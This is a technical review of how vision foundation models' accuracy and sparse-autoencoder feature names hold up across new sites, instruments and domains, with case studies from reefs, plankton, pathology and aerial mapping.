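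A smaller change to training may be enough for some tasks. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours while varying the stain and scanner in controlled ways. UNI2-h, Virchow and the slide-level backbone TITAN were fairly robust, particularly when the diagnostic classifier's training set included a few slides with varied stains. Such slides weaken the link between colour and diagnosis in the training data, so the classifier is less likely to use colour even if the backbone still records it.

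## Whether performance survives a new site, instrument or habitat

A classifier can be just as accurate at a new site even if the backbone's features reveal which hospital or reef an image came from, because the classifier may not use that information. Suppose a new site adds the same vector d to the features of every image. The scores of a linear probe with weights w then all shift by w·d. The probe still ranks the site's images in the same order, but if w·d is large, too many images fall on one side of a cut-off chosen at the old site. Measures such as the robustness index can detect d, but measuring its effect on accuracy requires a test at a new site. Accuracy can also fall when d is zero, for example because the new site has harder cases.

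Let A(S→T) be the accuracy of a system trained at site S and tested on images from site T. The usual measure of loss is A(S→S) − A(S→T), the drop from the old site to the new one, which includes any difference in difficulty between the two sites' images. The alternative, A(T→T) − A(S→T), uses the same test images for both scores and so isolates the effect of training at a different site, but it requires training images from the new site.

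### Splitting by site, patient or instrument

Researchers often shuffle all their images and set aside a random fifth for testing. If a site contributed m images, the chance that some land in both the training and test sets is 1 − 0.8^m − 0.2^m, or 89% for ten images and 99% for twenty. Almost every site in the test set has therefore also supplied training images, so a classifier that relies on recognising sites can still score well. Consecutive video frames and neighbouring patches of tissue make this worse, because a test image may nearly duplicate a training image. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* cites a finding that putting tissue from one patient in both sets can inflate estimated performance by up to 41%.

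The remedy is to keep all images from one site, patient or instrument in the same part of the data split. With few sites, researchers can train on all but one, test on that one, and repeat for each site. The grouping should match whatever will be new when the system is used. For instance, splitting by patient within one hospital can't reveal a failure on another hospital's scanner. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* therefore recommends reporting accuracy separately at each level, from slides to patients to institutions.

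### Reefs and a fjord

*How many labels do you need?* (Saleh and Rahimi Azghadi, 2026) tested four photo-trained backbones (DINOv2, CLIP, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B4) on five marine image datasets. DeepFish covers 20 habitats on the Great Barrier Reef, two others show corals in French Polynesia and the Red Sea, and a fourth shows animals in a murky Danish fjord. The fifth is AQUA20, on which Rost and colleagues had tested frozen DINOv3 features.

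The DeepFish task was to tell whether an image contains a fish. Saleh and Rahimi Azghadi trained on 19 of the 20 habitats, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this for every habitat. A linear probe on frozen DINOv2 features averaged a macro F1 of 0.70, against 0.67 for a fully fine-tuned EfficientNet-B4 and 0.63 for a fully fine-tuned ResNet-50. The lead over EfficientNet-B4 could easily be chance (P = 0.41). The evidence for the lead over ResNet-50 is weak, because its P value of 0.033 came from one of nine comparisons.

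DINOv2's score ranged from 0.23 to 1.00 across habitats, leaving out one that had no empty images. The standard deviation over 20 habitats was 0.28, which gives a standard error of 0.28/√20, or about 0.06. DeepFish has almost 40,000 images, but the number of habitats limits the precision of an estimate for new habitats. These averages are all for unseen habitats, so they compare the backbones but don't show how much each one's score dropped when the habitat was new.

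The other datasets have different categories from DeepFish, so a classifier needs some labels from them. Saleh and Rahimi Azghadi added a few labelled images per category to the DeepFish training images and fitted linear probes to frozen features. The table gives *balanced accuracy*, the average recall over categories, for AQUA20, the Polynesian corals and the fjord combined.

| Local labels per category | DINOv2 | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B4 | CLIP |
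|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

They recommend 10 to 20 labels per species, which they estimate takes one to four hours per site. This is enough for some sites but not all. With ten labels per species, DINOv2 reached 0.90 on AQUA20, so it must have averaged only about 0.65 on the other two. Its advantage over ResNet-50 had also nearly disappeared at that point. The scores for larger numbers of labels are somewhat inflated, because a category leaves the test once all its images are in the training set, and three of the coral categories have fewer than 20 images.

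Saleh and Rahimi Azghadi conclude that DINOv2 generalises because its features ignore the habitat, including water colour and the *substrate* (the sea floor or reef behind the animal). Their evidence is a comparison of how images from five habitats cluster in feature space, measured by the *silhouette score*. If a is an image's average distance to others in its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group, its score is

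(b − a) / max(a, b)

The average is near 1 when groups are tight and well separated, and near 0 when they overlap. DINOv2's features scored 0.66 when grouped by whether a fish was present and 0.26 when grouped by habitat. ResNet-50's features scored 0.17 and 0.62, respectively.

This is weak support for their conclusion. The researchers had adapted the DINOv2 in this comparison to DeepFish with *LoRA*, which trains small matrices added to a backbone's frozen weights, so the result doesn't describe the frozen features they recommend. They also did not vary water colour or substrate separately. When Shovo and colleagues simulated different kinds of water, frozen DINOv2 features changed. The two models also had nearly the same accuracy on unseen habitats despite the difference in clustering, with the LoRA-adapted DINOv2 averaging 0.64 and the fine-tuned ResNet-50 averaging 0.63.

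### Plankton from the laboratory to the sea

Biologists can grow plankton in cultures of a single species, which makes laboratory images easy to label. In *Cross-modal learning for plankton recognition*, Kareinen, Immonen and colleagues (2026) tested whether features learned from such images work on wild plankton. Their instrument photographs each particle and records how it scatters light and fluoresces as it passes a laser. They pretrained small networks to match each image with the light measurements from the same particle, which requires no species labels.

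Kareinen and colleagues used two networks to identify particles, one trained on cultures of 24 species and the other on unlabelled particles sampled at a station in the Baltic Sea. They assigned each new particle the most common class among its three nearest neighbours in a set of 16 labelled examples per class. Using images alone, the EfficientNet-B0 pretrained on cultures correctly identified 91.6% of new culture images but only 66.0% of a separate set of images from the Baltic.

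Most of that 25.6-point drop seems to come from the Baltic images being harder. They cover 38 classes, and wild plankton vary more than cultures grown under stable conditions. On the same Baltic images, the network pretrained on images taken at sea reached 72.6%, so learning from cultures accounts for about 6.5 points of the drop. This figure is approximate because the sea-trained network had about 60% more training images. However, those images also differed from the ones it was tested on, since they came from a different year and a different unit of the instrument.

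The 91.6% is probably an overestimate as well. The researchers split the culture images at random, and each species came from its own culture, so anything peculiar to a culture could help identify the species.

Rohan, Shayan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward AI-Driven Phytoplankton Event Detection from Image Classification*, trained networks to recognise eight kinds of phytoplankton in the Gulf of Naples, then tested them, without further training or any local labels, on images from the same type of instrument in Swedish waters. They split the Naples images by recording session, so that all images from one place and day stayed together.

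The result depended heavily on how the images were resized. With each image stretched into a square, a small network called MobileNetV3 was right 96.5% of the time in Naples and 9.7% in Swedish waters, below the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight kinds. With the proportions kept and the edges padded, it scored 94.6% in Naples and 66.4% in Swedish waters. Stretching makes a long chain of cells look compact, and this may distort the two collections differently.

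Across seven ways of preparing the images, accuracy stayed between 92% and 97% in Naples but ranged from 5% to 66% in Swedish waters. Splitting by session therefore revealed almost nothing about this failure. The highest Swedish figure, 66.4%, is optimistic because Rohan and colleagues chose padding partly for its results on the Swedish images. It also covers only the four kinds whose labels matched exactly in both collections.

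For monitoring, classifying individual images matters less than detecting whether a harmful species is increasing. Rohan and colleagues therefore computed the share of images in each Naples session that the classifier, now an EfficientNet-B0, assigned to any of the eight kinds. These shares correlated at 0.97 with those from expert labels and differed from them by 4.3 percentage points on average.

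Combining predictions cancels random errors but not systematic ones. If the true share is π, and the classifier finds a fraction r of the target images and wrongly flags a fraction q of the others, the expected predicted share is

rπ + q(1 − π) = q + (r − q)π

With the network's actual recall, r = 0.93, and an invented false-positive rate, q = 0.05, a true share of 10% appears as 13.8%. Adding more images doesn't correct this error. The correlation between the predicted and true shares stays high because they still rise and fall together.

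The results fit this pattern. The classifier overestimated the share by more than five points in 21 of 76 sessions and underestimated it by that much in only one. When Rohan and colleagues combined seven sessions at a time, the correlation rose to 0.985, but the average error grew slightly, to 4.9 points. They describe the remaining errors as mostly short-term noise, but combining sessions should have reduced such noise.

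At a new site, r and q may both change, so an alarm with a threshold set in Naples could go off constantly or never. Rohan and colleagues did not test this, because they combined predictions only for Naples, mostly over sessions used to develop the model. In 11 held-out sessions, the method found both periods of elevated occurrence without a false alarm, but this sample is too small to establish reliability. Combining predictions over time can make an imperfect classifier useful at a familiar site, but there is no evidence yet that this works at a new one.

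### Prostate and skin slides

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* tests performance across a smaller change, from one slide to another at the same hospital. It contains nine prostate biopsies from nine patients, divided into patches of benign tissue and of cancer graded by *Gleason pattern*, which describes how abnormal the glands look. The difference between patterns 3 and 4 can determine whether doctors treat a cancer or only monitor it.

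The benchmark uses nearest neighbours to compare seven tissue-trained backbones in two tests. In the first, the labelled and test patches come from the same slide. In the second, the labelled patches come from eight slides and the test patches from the ninth. Accuracy ranged from 71.5% to 79.6% within a slide and from 47.2% to 59.7% on a new one.

Part of that gap comes from differences in the mix of classes between slides. Based on the benchmark's patch counts, always choosing a slide's most common class would be right 55% of the time on average, while always choosing pattern 4, the most common class overall, would be right 46% of the time. A classifier that ignored the tissue could therefore show a nine-point gap. On new slides, the lead over these baselines fell from 24 points to 13 for HistoEncoder, a backbone pretrained on prostate tissue, and from 16 points to one for Virchow2.

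HistoEncoder, the best backbone on new slides, also had the features that identified the slide most accurately, at 90.3% compared with 81.0% for Virchow2. Its larger patches may explain some of its lead on new slides, because they were 512 pixels wide instead of 224 and showed more of the surrounding tissue. All these figures need some caution, because the paper also reports median accuracies of 70% to 80% on individual new slides, which is hard to reconcile with averages of 47% to 60%.

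In *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*, Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2025) froze eight tissue-trained backbones and compared two classifiers on 621 slides of six kinds of skin tumour. The slides came from hospitals in Valencia and Granada, which have different scanners. One classifier learns how much weight to give each patch. The other averages a slide's features and picks the tumour type with the most similar average. The researchers also reduced each slide's features to two dimensions and computed a silhouette score by hospital. The table gives results for seven of the backbones.

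| Backbone | Clustering by hospital | Accuracy, learned weights | Accuracy, nearest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLIP | 0.69 | 67.5% | 59.9% |
| GPFM | 0.62 | 80.9% | 62.1% |
| UNI | 0.60 | 80.8% | 68.7% |
| Virchow2 | 0.30 | 86.8% | 77.8% |
| CHIEF | 0.28 | 80.8% | 62.5% |
| CONCH | 0.10 | 83.0% | 72.4% |
| KEEP | 0.03 | 81.8% | 72.9% |

Meseguer and colleagues conclude that less biased features improve classification. Across all eight backbones, clustering by hospital explained 35% of the variance in accuracy for a classifier with learned weights and 43% for one that picks the class with the nearest average. But much of this comes from PLIP, which was trained on pathology images posted on Twitter and may be weak for other reasons. Without PLIP, the figures fall to about 9% and 26%. GPFM and KEEP differ greatly in how strongly they cluster by hospital, but they scored within one point of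 each other with learned weights and 11 points apart with nearest averages. A classifier with learned weights that is trained on both hospitals may therefore learn to ignore the differences between them, while simple averages are still affected by those differences.

The researchers pooled the slides from both hospitals before splitting them, so none of these accuracies measures performance at an unseen hospital. Knowing which hospital a slide came from also helps somewhat in predicting the diagnosis, since dermatofibromas (benign skin tumours) make up 38% of Valencia's slides and 26% of Granada's. Training on one hospital's slides and testing on the other's would show whether clustering predicts a loss of accuracy.

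### Aerial and satellite maps

In *GeoDINO*, Cheng, Shang and colleagues (2026) used aerial images and a map of surface height to label every pixel as building, tree, car and so on. They trained systems on one German town and tested them on another. A frozen DINOv3 with a decoder trained on Vaihingen reached a mean intersection over union of 82.9% there and 57.6% in Potsdam. The wavelengths also changed, from near-infrared, red and green in the Vaihingen images to visible colours in these Potsdam images.

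In further tests, changing the town lowered the score more than changing the wavelengths. A frozen DINOv3 system trained on visible Potsdam images scored 83.7% on near-infrared images of Potsdam but 53.9% on Vaihingen. Matching the wavelengths raised the Vaihingen score only to 58.1%. Accuracy also varied widely by category. The system trained on visible Potsdam images correctly labelled 98.9% of Vaihingen's building pixels but only 5.9% of its low-vegetation pixels. Faulkenberry and Prasad's system also had trouble with crops and grass.

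In the test with matching wavelengths, adapting DINOv3 to Potsdam with LoRA worked better on Vaihingen than freezing the backbone. LoRA raised the score from 58.1% to 72.0%, while fine-tuning all the weights lowered it to 53.3%.

Cheng and colleagues also trained two simple classifiers on Vaihingen, one using height and the other average colour. The height classifier was less accurate in Vaihingen but kept 78% of its F1 score in Potsdam. The colour classifier kept 26%, or 48% when the wavelengths matched. The cue that works best at the training site may therefore be a poor choice for a new one.

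One study of satellite images divided scenes of Hunan province in China into a western and an eastern half. Its own system, which uses height to guide the adaptation of DINOv3, scored 52.7% on the eastern test images when trained in the east and 42.0% when trained in the west. On the western test images, it scored 49.7% with western training and 47.7% with eastern training. Training in the other half therefore lowered the score on the same test images by 10.6 points in the east and 2.0 in the west. All the scenes came from the Sentinel-2 satellites, so this tests a change of region but not of sensor.

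### Comparing the drops

The table shows the usual drop in score, in percentage points, from familiar to new conditions. Scores are accuracy, except for the reef (macro F1) and the maps (mean intersection over union). SAM, which was trained to outline objects in photographs, is the backbone of one of the rival systems Cheng and colleagues tested.

| Change | Backbone | Pretraining | Familiar | New | Drop |
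|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reef habitat | DINOv2, frozen | Photographs | No matching score | 0.70 | Unknown |
| Plankton, laboratory to sea | EfficientNet-B0 | In-domain | 91.6 | 66.0 | 25.6 |
| Phytoplankton, Naples to Sweden, padded | MobileNetV3 | Not stated | 94.6 | 66.4 | 28.2 |
| Phytoplankton, Naples to Sweden, stretched | MobileNetV3 | Not stated | 96.5 | 9.7 | 86.8 |
| Prostate, new slide | HistoEncoder, frozen | In-domain | 79.6 | 59.7 | 19.9 |
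| Prostate, new slide | Virchow2, frozen | In-domain | 71.8 | 47.2 | 24.6 |
| Skin tumours, new hospital | Virchow2, frozen | In-domain | 86.8 (hospitals pooled) | Not tested | Unknown |
| Vaihingen to Potsdam | SAM, adapted | Photographs | 85.2 | 57.7 | 27.5 |
| Vaihingen to Potsdam | DINOv3, frozen | Photographs or satellite images, not stated | 82.9 | 57.6 | 25.3 |
| Hunan, west to east | DINOv3, adapted | Photographs or satellite images, not stated | 49.7 | 42.0 | 7.7 |

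In-domain pretraining clearly doesn't prevent large drops, since both the plankton network and the prostate backbones had been trained on in-domain images. But it is unclear from the table whether photo-trained backbones lose more or less than in-domain ones, because no test compares the two on the same change of site. The drops also follow very different kinds of change. Virchow2 lost about as many points on a new slide from the same hospital as DINOv3 did on a new town, partly because the mix of tissue differed from slide to slide.

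A direct comparison would freeze one backbone of each kind, train the same type of classifier on each with the same labels, and test both at sites held out from training. It would also need a classifier trained at each new site, to separate the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the images.

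## Whether a feature's name holds in a new domain

Researchers can't tell from a drop in accuracy at a new site which features changed. To find out, they can look at the named entries of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, such as the RAD-DINO entry that a language model described as a drain or catheter crossing the lung. But the name helps at another hospital only if the entry still responds to drains there. The problem is harder with a backbone trained on photographs, because a name that fits photographs may not fit scans or tissue at all.

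### How an entry gets its name

Naming usually takes three steps. Researchers run a large set of images, the *naming set*, through the backbone and the sparse autoencoder, and collect the images in which an entry is strongest. A person or a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text and answers in words, then describes what those images share. Finally, someone tests the description, for example by asking a judge to pick it out from several alternatives.

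Other methods search a list of names for the best match. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the search as

ĉ = the c in C that maximises sim(f, c; D)

where f(x) is the entry's value for image x, c(x) is the probability that x shows the concept c, C is the list and D is the naming set. The similarity can be accuracy, AUROC or intersection over union. An early method, Network Dissection, needs a naming set in which people have labelled every concept. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) accepts any unlabelled images and any list of words. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) does away with the list as well, since general-purpose models propose the candidate names.

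All these methods find the best name for the naming set, which may be too small to settle the matter. Suppose D has n images and a share ρ of them show the concept. Yan and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured AUROC of every name in the list is within r of its true value, where

r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) )

and |C| is the number of names. With 10,000 images, 1,000 names and δ = 0.05, r is 0.05 for a concept that appears in half the images. For a concept that appears in one image in a thousand, r is 0.73, which guarantees almost nothing. Many of the details that interest specialists are that rare.

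Accuracy takes fewer images to measure well, but it barely distinguishes one rare concept from another. In one simulation, the feature is active on 5% of images and the concept appears in 0.1%. The intended name agrees with the feature on 95.08% of images, while a name that applies to no images would agree on 95%.

The guarantee also assumes that the naming set is a random sample of the images people will apply the name to. If the naming set contains only photographs, the guarantee does not cover X-rays. Yan and colleagues propose drawing many random samples from the naming set, naming the entry on each, and reporting the set of possible names. This shows how much the name varies between samples of one collection, but not whether another collection would produce a different name.

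### Organs in a photo-trained backbone

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, tried automatic naming on medical scans. They trained dictionaries on frozen features from three backbones: DINOv3, BiomedParse (which was built for biomedical images), and an untrained copy of BiomedParse. The images were 909,873 slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans. For each backbone, they tried 32 combinations of dictionary size and sparsity. Each dictionary has four nested levels. The smallest must reconstruct the features on its own, and each larger one adds detail.

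To measure how pure an entry is, they took the ten slices in which it was strongest and listed the organs in each. *Coherence*, C, is the number of organs two slices share divided by the number that appear in either, averaged over all pairs of slices. *Specificity* is

S = 1 − H / log 121

where H is the entropy of the organ counts, a measure of how evenly they spread over the 121 possible labels. Purity is C × S. If all ten slices show the same three organs, C is 1, S is 0.77 and purity is 0.77. If all ten show the same 20 organs, purity is only 0.38. An entry that responds precisely to one abdominal organ can therefore score lower than an equally precise entry for part of a leg, because a slice through the abdomen contains more organs.

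Where the table gives two numbers, they are the range across the 32 dictionaries. Purity is the average for the ten purest entries in each dictionary, and the AUROC scores are for recognising anatomy.

| Measure | DINOv3 | BiomedParse | Untrained BiomedParse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 0.356–0.714 | 0.036–0.394 | 0.038–0.202 |
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.649–0.841 | 0.890–0.941 | 0.587–0.915 |
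| AUROC, original features | 0.912 | 0.907 | Not reported |
| AUROC, dictionary entries | Best about 0.85 | Best about 0.82 | 0.606–0.651 |
| Correct descriptions chosen | 83 of 100 | 70 of 100 | Not tested |

Some dictionaries reconstructed the untrained network's features better than any dictionary reconstructed DINOv3's, but the entries in those dictionaries were of little use for recognising anatomy. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that a dictionary's entries are meaningful. There was no untrained DINOv3 for comparison, and DINOv3's architecture differs from BiomedParse's, so it is unclear how much of DINOv3's purity came from training.

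DINOv3's lead in purity also applies only to its best entries. Coherent entries, whose top slices shared more organs than random groups of slices did, were about as common in BiomedParse. The deepest level of the dictionary chosen for each backbone had 2,610 coherent entries for BiomedParse and 2,361 for DINOv3. When a classifier could use only ten entries, BiomedParse kept 87.8% of its original AUROC and DINOv3 kept 82.4%. Counting only the AUROC above 0.5, the level expected from guessing, they kept about 73% and 61%.

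For the naming test, Wesp and colleagues took the 100 purest entries of each chosen dictionary. For each entry, they took the 20 slices in which it was strongest and selected the five that differed most from one another. The vision-language model MedGemma received these five slices, along with the scan type, orientation, anatomy and patient demographics, and wrote a description. In a separate call, MedGemma received the same slices and five descriptions, four of them written for other entries, and had to pick the one written for that entry. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

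The scores of 83 and 70 are well above that, but the test was easy in two ways. The judge saw the same slices MedGemma had used to write the description, so the test doesn't show whether the description fits other slices. The four wrong descriptions came from randomly chosen entries, so the judge may often have needed only to tell a head from a pelvis. A harder test would use new slices and take the wrong descriptions from entries that respond to similar anatomy.

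Wesp and colleagues suggest that the richness of a backbone's features matters more for interpretability than whether its training images match the domain. Their results fit that explanation, but the two backbones also differ in architecture and training method. The purity score relies on organ labels, and no clinician checked the descriptions. The study is still good evidence that a photo-trained backbone has directions for organs and scan types. Because the scans show only normal anatomy, it doesn't show whether the backbone also has directions for diseases, which matter more to a radiologist.

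### Fish parts and butterfly wings

Biology allows a stricter check because experts have already catalogued many of the parts that a dictionary should find. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on DINOv3's patch features for 56,300 fish images, without labels for body parts. They then looked for the dictionary entry that best predicted each of ten parts, such as the head, eye and dorsal fin, that people had outlined in 4,600 other images.

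The best entries had a mean average precision of 0.54, and for seven of the ten parts the best entry reached at least 0.3. Parts that covered more of the images scored higher, and rare parts scored clearly lower. This is a drawback for fields such as plankton research, where a small spine can distinguish two species.

Labels played no role in training the dictionary, but the researchers did use them to find the right entries among thousands. The result shows that entries for fish anatomy exist, but a biologist without labels might not have found them. A second experiment came closer to that situation. *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* are butterfly species that have evolved to look alike, and specialists tell them apart by small differences in the wings. Beattie and colleagues trained dictionaries on 24,800 butterfly images and ranked the entries by how well each one separated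 the two species:

selectivity = 2 × |AUROC − 0.5|

This ranking needs species labels but no list of traits. A co-author who is an expert on these wings examined the five highest-ranked entries for each of three pairs of lookalike subspecies. In each pair, three to five of these entries matched a known trait. The top entry always matched one, which was the fringe of the hindwing, the shape of the hindwing's rays, or the position of the red patch on the forewing. The strongest *melpomene* image for the ray entry was a mislabelled *erato*.

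The expert knew which traits to look for and rated only highly ranked entries, so it is unclear how often a randomly chosen entry would also have seemed to match. Fish and butterfly pictures are much closer to DINOv3's training images than CT slices are.

### Named entries at other hospitals

A feature's name must also hold for images from a different collection. In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) tested this for prostate cancer using UNI2-h, a backbone trained on tissue images. They trained a dictionary of 2,048 entries on biopsies from one centre. They then took 812 small tissue cores on which panels of three pathologists had outlined different arrangements of glands and cancer cells, and continued training the dictionary together with an added layer that predicted these outlines from as few entries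 as possible. They named the entries after the arrangements the layer kept them for, which produced 69 named entries for six of the arrangements.

Adding up the entries for one arrangement at each spot gives a map of where that arrangement occurs. The map for *cribriform* glands, which have a sieve-like pattern of holes, reached an AUROC of 0.899 on cores from panels not used in its training. On patches from another hospital, it reached 0.849 without any retraining. Within tissue of Gleason pattern 4, where the task was to separate cribriform glands from other forms of the same grade, it reached 0.789. A full segmentation network trained on the same pathologists' labels scored lower on those last two tests, at 0.822 and 0.746, so reading the map from named entries did not reduce performance. But the 0.849 comes from only 21 patients, and its 95% interval runs from 0.723 to 0.984.

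Maps of pattern 5, the most abnormal grade, were also accurate on 101 new cores. The AUROC ranged from 0.846 to 0.919, depending on which of six pathologists supplied the reference labels.

The name for *comedonecrosis*, dead cells in the middle of a tumour gland, was much less well supported. Its map reached only 0.719, and just one of its five entries was more closely associated with comedonecrosis than with any other arrangement. Most of the five are also in the set for *cords*, another form of pattern 5, because pathologists often outline the two together. A feature named for one thing may therefore detect something that often appears with it, much as a classifier for collapsed lungs can learn to detect the chest drains used to treat them.

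When slides came from a Hamamatsu scanner instead of a Leica scanner, the reconstruction error was about the same (0.25 and 0.26), but the named entries' share of all activity in tumour tissue fell from 0.38 to 0.31. Agreement with two of the three pathologists on the overall grade also fell, from 0.80 and 0.75 to 0.66 and 0.63. The Hamamatsu slides have grades but no outlines, so nobody can check directly whether the names still fit.

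Zafeiriou and colleagues also tested whether the grade depends on the named entries. Setting the named entries for a pattern to zero removed 97.6% of the network's calls for pattern 3, 48.7% for pattern 4 and 89.9% for pattern 5. As a control, they zeroed random sets of unnamed entries matched for size and activity, and none of these reduced the calls by more than 15%. About half of the pattern 4 calls remained, so much of what the network uses for that grade lies outside the named entries.

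Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, applied the same idea to abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results. They trained dictionaries at one hospital and applied them unchanged to three other groups of patients. At the first hospital, the dictionary entries had 4,463 significant associations with diseases that patients developed one to four years later. In two of the new groups, 69% and 74% of these associations reappeared. In the third, from another state, 55% of the associations based on scans and reports reappeared.

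An association that reappears at other hospitals suggests the entry still responds to much the same thing, but it doesn't confirm the name. One entry for CT scans, for example, was associated with 96 of the 141 diseases in the study, and between 73 and 93 of those associations reappeared in each new group. Holland and colleagues have not established what this entry responds to, and call it an uncharacterised pattern around the liver and bile ducts.

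Images from all these hospitals were similar enough for one backbone and one dictionary to work on them. The prostate images show the same organ, with the same kind of stain, as the images the dictionary was trained on. They test a domain shift that is smaller than the change from photographs to tissue.

### One entry, several names

The best-known objection to naming features comes from research on language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the ten sentences that most activated each neuron they studied in the language model BERT, using four sets of text. Neuron 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs in text from the website Quora, historical events or opening dates in Wikipedia, and people taking things out of bags and pockets in novels. Each set on its own suggested a clear name, but across all four the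 neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

An entry's or neuron's value measures how far a feature vector lies in one direction, so its top examples are those whose vectors lie farthest in that direction. If two collections occupy different regions of the space, their top examples show different things. Each set still looks coherent, because nearby vectors tend to have similar meanings. The top examples for randomly chosen directions showed a recognisable pattern in 82% of cases, about as often as those for neurons (80%), compared with 14% for random groups of sentences. A coherent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction has a meaning of its own.

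Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish *global* concepts from *dataset-level* ones. Moving along the direction of a global concept makes the concept more common from any starting point, while for a dataset-level concept this holds only within the region that one collection occupies. Image features meet the conditions for mistaking a dataset-level concept for a global one. Tissue patches from different hospitals lie far enough apart for de Jong and colleagues' classifiers to identify the hospital almost perfectly, and nearest-neighbour search works only because nearby images are alike.

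Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found similar instability in an image network. They used Network Dissection to name 123 neurons in a scene-recognition ResNet-18 twice, each time with a different collection of labelled photographs. Some names agreed, such as "plant" and "potted plant", but 60 neurons received very different ones. Neuron 239 was named "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other. Neither name fitted well, as the neuron's active regions had an intersection over union of only 0.07 with pool tables and 0.17 with horses.

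They also fitted a separate direction for each of 32 concepts in each collection. The directions separated images with and without the concept fairly well, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, so they were almost at right angles. Many different directions can separate the same two groups of images, so this low similarity is not strong evidence that the concept fails to carry over. Testing each direction on the other collection's images would show more clearly whether it does.

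Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a naming set that resembles the images the network was trained on. For a photo-trained backbone, this would mean using photographs to name the entries. But they also conclude that the resulting explanations apply only to images like those in the naming set, so explaining a diagnosis from an X-ray requires a naming set that also includes X-rays.

A simple precaution is to display a feature's top images from the old and new collections side by side. *Deephys* (Sarkar, Groth and colleagues, 2023) does this for neurons and also compares each neuron's highest values in the two collections. One neuron of an ImageNet network preferred old buildings in both photographs and sketches, and on sketches it reached 87% of its usual strength. Other neurons responded to images that did not fit their names. For example, the network classified a sketch of brain coral as wool,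 and the neurons most active on it were ones that preferred wool in photographs.

A feature can therefore stay strongly active even when its name no longer holds. In another of their tests, each handwritten digit had its own colour during training, and the researchers then reassigned the colours. A neuron that had responded most to green zeros kept 91% of its strength but now responded most to a different digit. A neuron that responded to the shape of a digit kept only 71%.

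### What changes with a new seed

Training a sparse autoencoder begins with random weights, and two runs on the same features learn different entries. To see how much this matters, Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained dictionaries from five random seeds on each of several sets of features, all from 4,000 everyday photographs. Li paired each sampled entry in one dictionary with a partner in another, choosing the pairs so that their directions agreed as closely as possible overall. Li then removed the entry and its partner in separate runs and compared how the backbone's output changed. If δ is the change from removing the entry and δ′ the change from removing its partner, the error is

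ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

summed over 500 test images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, which means that the two changes differ by no more than half the size of the first.

The share of pairs that passed varied widely:

- 12% for features from the sixth of DINOv2's twelve blocks
- 41% for the eleventh block of SigLIP, a backbone trained on images and their captions
- 70% for the eleventh block of DINOv2, with a dictionary half as large as in the other two tests

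No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners, so even 12% is far above chance. In an earlier trial, a full-sized dictionary for the same DINOv2 block had a pass rate of 41%, which suggests that smaller dictionaries are more reproducible. But only 8%, 33% and 58% of the sampled entries, respectively, had a passing partner in all four other dictionaries.

Two entries could deserve the same name even if removing them has different effects. Li tried to check this by naming each entry after the object category that accounted for at least half of its activity, but more than 90% of entries received no name, so Li could not make the comparison. The collection's labels cover whole objects, but many entries may respond to parts or textures.

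Groups of entries seem more dependable than single ones. Zafeiriou and colleagues repeated their naming procedure seven times, three times with newly trained dictionaries. The AUROC changed by less than 0.01 for five of the six maps, but ranged from 0.719 to 0.860 for comedonecrosis. Each run used the pathologists' labels to select the entries for each name again, so the name did not depend on any particular entry. By contrast, a finding about one numbered entry, such as the drain entry in RAD-DINO, may be hard to reproduce with another seed.

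### Carrying over a dictionary from photographs

There are two ways to interpret a photo-trained backbone on scientific images. One is to train a new dictionary on its features for those images, as Wesp and colleagues did for scans and Beattie and colleagues did for fish. The names then come from scientific images. The other is to reuse a dictionary that was trained and named on photographs. This takes less effort and would allow direct comparison between fields, but it works only if both the entries and their names still apply to scientific images.

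Most tests of the second approach go from photographs to other photographs or to artwork. Beattie and colleagues trained a dictionary on ImageNet and applied it to ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes. The share of variation that the dictionary failed to reconstruct rose from 21% to 27%. For 58% of ADE20K's object categories, some entry still reached an average precision of 0.3. But Beattie and colleagues matched entries to categories using ADE20K's own labels, so the result doesn't show whether names chosen on ImageNet would have been right.

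In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) also trained dictionaries on ImageNet. They fitted one linear classifier to DINOv2's features and another to the dictionary entries, then tested both on unfamiliar kinds of images of ImageNet's categories. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test images | DINOv2 features | Dictionary entries |
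|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 83.2 | 83.8 |
| New photographs | 75.0 | 75.5 |
| Pencil sketches | 62.2 | 63.4 |
| Deliberately difficult photographs | 58.2 | 61.8 |
| Paintings, cartoons and other artwork | 75.2 | 66.3 |

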